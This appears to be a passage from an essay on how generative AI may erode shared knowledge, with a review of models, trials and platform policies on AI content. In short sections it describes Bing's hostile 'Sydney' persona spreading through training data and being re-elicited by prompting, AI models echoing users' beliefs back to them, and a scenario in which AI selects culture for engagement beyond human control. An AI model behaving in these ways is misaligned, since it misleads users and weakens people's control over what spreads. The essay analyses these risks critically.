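| None | 100% | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| Fairly accurate | 22% | 82% | 92% | 76% |
| Very accurate | 2.5% | 59% | 99% | 58% |

Compared with having no AI, cooks are better off with fairly accurate AI but worse off with very accurate AI. The loss comes from what they all stop contributing when each of them sensibly takes the AI's advice.

Better pooling helps because each person's effort reaches more people, and because greater general knowledge makes learning more worthwhile. If ten times as many cooks pool their findings, the last figure in the table rises from 58% to 86%. But the returns diminish steeply. In very large communities, the level of AI accuracy at which welfare peaks rises only with the logarithm of I, so each equal increase in that level requires multiplying pooling by the same factor.

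#### When knowledge vanishes

In the table, general knowledge shrinks but survives. It can vanish at ordinary levels of AI accuracy only if a 1% fall in the reward for learning cuts people's effort by more than 4% (an elasticity above 4).

The number comes from comparing how fast effort and the effort needed to replace outdated knowledge fall as general knowledge, X, shrinks. When X is small, the reward for effort is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X to the power of half the elasticity. The effort needed is proportional to X². If the elasticity is 6, for example, halving X cuts effort to an eighth of its previous level but cuts the effort needed only to a quarter, so knowledge keeps falling. A community that starts with enough general knowledge can still avoid this decline, unless AI advice exceeds a certain accuracy. In that case, every community eventually loses all its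 general knowledge.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that Acemoglu and his co-authors never measure this elasticity. It probably differs between fields, since a medical student has to learn anatomy however good the AI is, but a home cook can stop experimenting at any time. According to MIT's summary of the model, learning is "sticky" in professions with mandatory training, so AI would erode shared knowledge there without eliminating it.

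#### Does AI add knowledge of its own?

The basic model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this as an approximation for fields where checking a claim is slow or costly. They accept that it fails where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. Their examples include AI that found faster ways to multiply matrices, so the assumption already fails in parts of mathematics.

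If AI supplies a steady flow of discoveries, general knowledge in the model can't fall to zero, though more accurate private advice still reduces it. This result assumes that the flow of discoveries stays fixed while the advice improves. In practice, the same progress in AI could improve both, and the discoveries might outweigh the lost human effort. A field where people learned much less for themselves but general knowledge kept growing would count against the theory. Mathematics may become such a field, but cooking is less likely to because people still have to taste the food.

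People in the model also do not return to learning when the advice fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn from an AI that tracked the population's average. Copying took little effort, but it left the population no better off overall, a result known as Rogers' paradox. The paradox disappeared when people could learn for themselves after copying failed. This works only where people can tell that copying has failed.

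### Hearing your own opinion back

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that people and AI could become confident in false beliefs by learning from each other. Suppose a cook suspects that salt stops lentils softening, and tells a chatbot so. Its makers train the next version on conversations like hers, and that version tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion, although it came partly from her.

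In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI estimate some quantity. Each user keeps making noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of λ₂. The AI gives each user's estimate a weight of λ₁. Nobody allows for the fact that the AI learned from the users. The group settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side measures how strong a belief is after it has passed from the users to the AI and back, relative to its original strength. If this ratio is below 1, the belief weakens with each round trip and the evidence outweighs it. If the ratio is above 1, the belief strengthens exponentially while new evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early mistakes outweigh later measurements.

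With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. If the weights stayed fixed as users were added, lock-in would seem certain for a popular chatbot, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If the AI gave each user a weight of 1/(N − 1), the left-hand side would equal λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves.

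This theory models tuning for approval directly, with λ₁ representing how strongly developers train the AI on users' preferences. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) reaches a related conclusion, that knowledge in its model loses accuracy faster when more of each new AI's training data comes from social content rather than earlier data.

#### A simulated debate and a year of real chats

Qiu's team also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read everyone's views and broadcast a summary, and the simulated people then revised their views. After many rounds, they largely agreed.

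The agents' agreement is unsurprising, since the researchers had told them how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. They also settled near one extreme on every topic, which is more interesting because simple averaging would have led them to the middle. But the researchers used one small model for every role, so this could be a quirk of that model.

For real-world evidence, the team used WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 people over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, six measures of variety all pointed to a loss after updates,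 but only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and his co-authors call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why variety dropped. A new version may attract different tasks, and a message shows what someone wanted help with, which may have little to do with what they believe. Lock-in also means that people keep a belief despite evidence against it, and nobody tested whether they do. An AI company could run a better test by randomly giving some users a model trained on recent conversations and others a model trained without them, then asking both groups questions with known answers. If the first group's beliefs became as accurate as the second group's and were as easy to correct, that would count against the hypothesis.

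### One model or many

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, study only style. In their model, each writer has a preferred style r and moves part of the way, λ, towards the AI's style q:

long-run style = (1 − λ) × r + λ × q

If everyone uses the same AI and λ is 0.6, the difference between any two writers shrinks to 40% of what they would prefer. If all writers have the same λ, retraining the AI on their writing changes the style they move towards, but they end up the same distance apart. In simulations where λ differed from writer to writer, retraining did reduce variety further.

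Personalised AI preserves more variety. If a share ρ of each update comes from the writer's own text and the rest from everybody's, the remaining difference is

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

With λ at 0.6 and ρ at two-thirds, 67% of the difference survives. In a simulation of 100 writers, the final variety score rose from 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation. That is good for style but may be bad for accuracy. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, and a false belief can become locked in just as well when an echo chamber contains only one person.

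#### Why writers conform too much

In another version of the model, writers choose λ. Familiar prose is easier to read, but a writer loses something by giving up her own voice. She also values standing out from other writers, but doesn't consider that her distinctive style helps them stand out too. If she gives familiar prose a weight of 2, and her own voice and standing out a weight of 1 each, she will move halfway to the AI's style, although writers as a group would be best off if nobody moved. Variety, measured by squared differences, then falls to a quarter of the level that is best for the group.

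If nobody values standing out, conforming is just useful standardisation. The model therefore can't show that monoculture is harmful until someone measures how much writers value distinctiveness. It also leaves out editors, friends and books, which influence how people write.

#### Do competing models differ?

The shared-model version leaves out the choice many writers have between several companies' chatbots. The hopeful view is in the title of a 2025 paper, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. But different companies' models already give very similar answers to open-ended requests, so several chatbots may have much the same effect as one. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that if a few models supply most of what people read, their owners gain power over which subjects people consider important. The monoculture theory would look much weaker if people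 who had used the same chatbot for years wrote no more alike than people who had used different ones or none.

### Culture that needs no people

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) take the broadest view in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treating beliefs, practices and works of art as competing to spread, as genes do. Until now, culture has needed people to spread it, which limits the harm it can do. For example, a recipe that poisons a village's cooks will soon have few people left to teach it. Useful practices, meanwhile, help the communities that keep them.

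AI could weaken this limit by writing, choosing and passing on culture. A practice might then spread because AI systems handle it easily, whether or not it helps anyone. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those conversations and articles entered later training data. Other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1, would then behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

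Societies slowly learn to resist harmful content, as they did with spam. AI optimised for engagement could generate and test content for its power to hold attention much faster than people learn to resist it. Even if AI selected only for what people like, the result could be appealing and very harmful. In a milder outcome, human culture flourishes but has little influence, which the paper compares to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America today.

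Sydney is weak support for this theory. AI companies noticed the personality and now usually modify their products to suppress it, so people still decided what spread. A harmful practice that users enjoyed would be a harder test of whether people keep that control. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that theories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been rapid so far, but greater ability does not by itself mean that people will let AI choose their culture.

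#### Another printing press?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare AI models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which also summarise what many people know and lose detail in the process. A price, for example, sums up a great deal about supply and demand but leaves out pollution. Farrell and colleagues reject the idea that AI models are agents in the making. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes language models in a post about the article as "a new form of information retrieval".

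On this view, AI could make culture either more or less uniform. Models tend to be most accurate about common situations, which favours uniformity. But people could also build many different models and have them debate one another. Earlier technologies did harm too, and people responded with institutions such as peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance for banking. Farrell and his co-authors stress that these institutions took sustained effort and did not always work well.

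The comparison is a good reason to doubt that decline is inevitable, but a theory that allows for both outcomes is hard to test. The article's description of the technology is also out of date. It holds that large models can't invent as people do and that making them bigger won't change this, but AI has since produced several proofs that it could not have retrieved, because nobody had written them before. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay, still calls it a category error to treat such models as self-motivated agents in the making.

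Kulveit's argument, however, requires AI to take over the selection of culture, and AI can make discoveries without doing that. Recommender systems, unlike printing presses, already choose much of what people see, but they still learn mainly from human reactions. Researchers could track how much widely read material no person wrote, chose or checked, and whether harmful items in that group last longer than similar ones that people oversee. If people kept rejecting both equally quickly, the limit that Kulveit and colleagues describe would still hold.

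## Can the effects be prevented or reversed?

Google has demoted large amounts of cheaply made content before. Around 2010, companies known as content farms published articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines. People wrote those articles, but the incentives were much like those behind AI slop.

### Google against the content farms

Demand Media, the owner of the how-to site eHow, used algorithms to turn popular searches into assignments for freelancers, who earned $15 to $20 a story on average. An analyst quoted in Mangalindan's *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (2011) said the company produced two million articles in a year. Some were useful, but they also included instructions for putting on a Speedo. eHow had several articles on some topics, such as how to spot a fake Rolex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*.

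In February 2011 Google released a ranking update known as Panda, which demoted sites that copied others or were of little use. According to Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), it noticeably affected 11.8% of searches. Google had just released a browser extension that let people block sites from their results. The update didn't use data from the extension, but it dealt with 84% of the several dozen sites that people blocked most. So it seems to have matched what these users wanted, although people who install a blocker may not be typical.

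The first version hit rivals such as Mahalo but missed eHow, as Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?*, reported. In April, Google (2011) extended the update to English-language searches worldwide and began using data on blocked sites in some cases. This time eHow fell, but estimates of how far depend on the measure:

- The consultancy Sistrix estimated a 66% drop in its visibility in search results, which the company disputed, according to Adweek's *Demand Media*.
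- Its share of the traffic leaving Google fell by 29%, according to data in Search Engine Land's *Hitwise Data Pegs Panda Impact On Demand Media Sites At 40%*.
- Demand Media itself reported a 12% drop in eHow's page views.

The company responded by publishing less and putting more effort into longer articles and video. Freelancers told Mangalindan that the assignments on offer had fallen from tens of thousands a day to 500 or fewer. This seemed to work for a while. In late 2012, page views on the company's sites were 24% higher than a year earlier, mainly because of eHow and the fitness site Livestrong, according to OnlineDomain's *Demand Media Reports Q4 and 2012 Results* (2013).

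The recovery did not last. eHow's American visitors fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2015, Demand Media reported that revenue from its content business fell 44% from the year before, mainly because of falling traffic to eHow and lower advertising income.

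Panda is an encouraging precedent for AI-made content because it made bulk publishing less profitable without Google needing to know who had written each page. But these figures describe one company's traffic and don't measure whether readers ended up better informed. The update also did not end content farming. Many content farms now use AI, and in 2025 about two-thirds of how-to searches on Bing still brought up at least one site made mostly of AI text.

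### Changing what feeds reward

Companies can intervene at several steps of the loop. They can penalise dishonest tactics during training, and having a chatbot generate several answers at once can recover some variety. Most measures now in use act later, by changing what feeds show and what creators earn.

Meta already gives some weight to users' survey answers when it ranks Reels, and in its test this raised engagement as well as ratings. In *Retentive Relevance*, another Meta team, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, instead asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They trained a model on the answers to predict the chance of a favourable reply. A video gets a fixed boost if that chance is above 76%, loses points if it is below 38%, and otherwise keeps its ordinary score.

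In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reports of bad content fell by about 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The change did not reduce engagement, but the gains were small. The question is also very close to the company's own goal, since people may expect to return for videos they wish they could stop watching. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish any long-run value to users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish the results, which would help show the long-run effects.

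The longest independent trial, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 American election and included 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X. A control group kept their ordinary feeds, while a browser extension gave the others one of five alternatives. Two of these moved constructive posts up, and one of them also moved toxic posts down. Two others replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that both parties' supporters should like. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources. All five reflected the researchers' idea of a good feed rather than users' stated preferences.

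The new feeds reduced average daily use of Facebook by about 22 seconds and Reddit by 12 seconds, but increased use of X by 19 seconds. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly in the groups that got extra news or posts challenging stereotypes.

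The trial found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds were up to 15% added news. This is the most relevant result for claims about what people know, and it is discouraging. The effect on polarisation is also uncertain. The team had planned to test ten outcomes, and if these were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one passing a 5% significance test by luck. But a similar experiment on X, by Piccardi and colleagues, found a change of about two points, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

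The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. Creators also had no reason to change what they made for a few thousand people, so the trial, like the earlier Facebook experiment, could not measure any effect on creators' work.

#### Asking people what they want

Another approach is to interview users about what they want to see and build a feed from their answers. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred the feed built from their interview, 29% preferred the baseline feed and 23% had no preference. When a structured manual method replaced the interview, only 33% preferred the new feed and 28% preferred the baseline. People may find it easier to explain what they want in conversation, but preferring a feed doesn't show that they learn more from it.

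Feeds built on stated preferences may also favour views that users already hold. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what participants in their Twitter audit said they wanted, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it may have reinforced echo chambers. Readers are good at judging whether they want a recipe at the top of the page, but worse at judging whether an article about a war has left out the other side's case.

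Settings are an easier way to state a preference, but how well they work depends on how well the platform sorts its content. Instagram lets users choose topics for their Reels. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* describes a request for snowboarding that returned a clip of freestyle skiing. The reporter could also ask to see less "AI", but suspected that this would hide videos about AI instead of videos made with it.

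### What platforms have announced

Almost every large platform now has some restriction on AI-made content. Hutchinson (2026), in *Can the apps stop AI slop?*, lists the main ones as of August 2026:

| Platform | Measure | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Limits earnings from AI-made copies of other creators' content | Payment |
| X | Limits earnings from AI-made deepfakes | Payment |
| Snapchat | Stops recommending wholly AI-made videos in its Spotlight feed | Ranking |
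| Pinterest | Lets users limit AI-made content in their feeds | User control |
| LinkedIn | Lets users report comments as AI slop | User reports |
| TikTok | Expands labels and user education | Labels |
| Reddit | Takes more action against AI-made spam | Removal |
| Instagram | Lets users opt out of AI remixes of their posts | Reuse |

These are announcements, and the list includes no figures for their effects. The limits on earnings look most promising, because bulk producers publish for money and the content farms cut back when their traffic fell. LinkedIn's reports will be less useful if people accuse human writers of using AI as readily as they do elsewhere. Snapchat's rule should be easier to apply than a ban on all use of AI, but creators may be able to avoid it by adding a few seconds of their own footage.

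### When labels help

Some platforms, including YouTube, require creators to label certain AI-made content. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models who gains from such a rule. Creators can work by hand or use AI, which costs less and may produce better or worse content. Viewers value a labelled item at a fraction of its quality, and that fraction varies between creators because viewers mind AI more in some subjects than in others. If creators don't have to disclose, the platform labels whatever its detector flags.

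Suppose AI content is as good as human content, with a quality of 1, but costs 0.25 to make instead of 0.5. The platform keeps 30% of the revenue, its detector is right 60% of the time, and f is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A creator who works by hand earns 0.7 − 0.5, or 0.2. One who uses AI and discloses it earns 0.7 × f − 0.25, which is more than 0.2 only if f is above 0.64. In the table, the penalty is set just large enough to stop creators from hiding their use of AI.

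| | No duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who use AI | 60% | 36% |
| Average engagement per item | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Average profit per creator | 0.27 | 0.24 |

In one case, a disclosure rule raises the platform's engagement by about 5% and cuts creators' profit by about 11%. Across the whole model, the platform benefits from the rule only if AI's quality and cost savings are both moderate, and creators' total profit always falls. The rule raises the average quality of content only while AI's work is worse than people's. If AI's work becomes better, the rule discourages creators from using it.

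Two assumptions limit how far this applies to real platforms. The model treats engagement as a sign of quality, although content can have one without the other. It also assumes that a creator whom the detector wrongly flags can clear her name at no cost.

### Paying for originals

AI can also weaken people's reasons to make anything new, since it can draw on their work and then compete with them. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, model a platform that shares some of its AI revenue with creators who let its AI use their work. A creator gains by consenting if the fraction of AI revenue paid to creators is greater than

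her quality / (all human quality + the AI quality that comes from others' work)

Suppose one cook accounts for 40% of the quality on a recipe platform. If nobody else has consented, the platform has to pay out more than 40% of its AI revenue to persuade her. A cook who accounts for 5% would consent if the platform paid out more than 5%. The best cooks have the most reason to refuse, because their recipes would strengthen a competitor.

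Their position weakens as others consent. If the other cooks' recipes, worth 60, let the AI produce work that is also worth 60, the best cook's threshold falls to 40/160, or 25%. A small payment could therefore lead one cook after another to consent. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice can leave everyone worse off.

AI also lets creators borrow from one another, so each may be tempted to do less and rely on the rest. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) shows that two common ways of dividing attention, giving it all to the best item or sharing it in proportion to quality, can then fail to produce any stable outcome. A stable outcome does exist if each creator gets a fixed reward per unit of her own quality, however well her rivals do. But finding the rewards that produce the best content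 overall is computationally hard, and the platform needs a way to measure quality. If it uses clicks, it will reward whatever attracts them, even when that adds nothing to the quality of the content.

### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia relies on volunteers instead of payments, and its English edition has some of the strictest rules on AI writing. In August 2025, its editors agreed that they could nominate suspected AI-written articles for speedy deletion, because the ordinary process could leave an article up for a week. Signs of AI include citations to works that don't exist and leftover phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". In March 2026, the editors banned using AI to write or rewrite article text. People may still use it to copy-edit their own writing or translate articles from other language editions.

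There is little evidence yet of how well these rules work. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5% of 3,000 new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 were AI-made. Repeating the estimate with the same detector would show whether the share has fallen. Ilyas Lebleu, who founded a group of editors that cleans up AI text, called speedy deletion a "band-aid" when it began. The rules also can't protect the smaller editions that uncorrected machine translation has damaged.

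### Costs and conflicts of interest

Enforcement can harm people who did nothing wrong. At the 4.5% error rate that Visokay and colleagues found on old web pages, a platform with a million human-written posts a day would falsely flag 45,000 of them. A detector's result should therefore not be the only ground for a penalty. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's editing software has warned people when they paste text that carries a chatbot's metadata. This approach is safer because metadata is much stronger evidence than prose style and the only consequence is a warning.

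Limits on AI are also harder on people who write in a second language, such as the researchers in Asia whose output rose most with language models. Wikipedia's exception for copy-editing could help these writers, but an editor who sees only the finished article may not be able to tell whether a chatbot corrected its grammar or wrote it.

The platforms also have a conflict of interest because they promote AI tools while policing what people make with them. Hutchinson thinks they have overestimated their users' enthusiasm for AI and expects one of them to ban AI-made content completely. A ban would test whether users prefer a feed without it, but it would not change the ranking of the recipe site's first page, which a person wrote. A ranking that took account of whether the soup turned out well would demote that page regardless of who wrote it.
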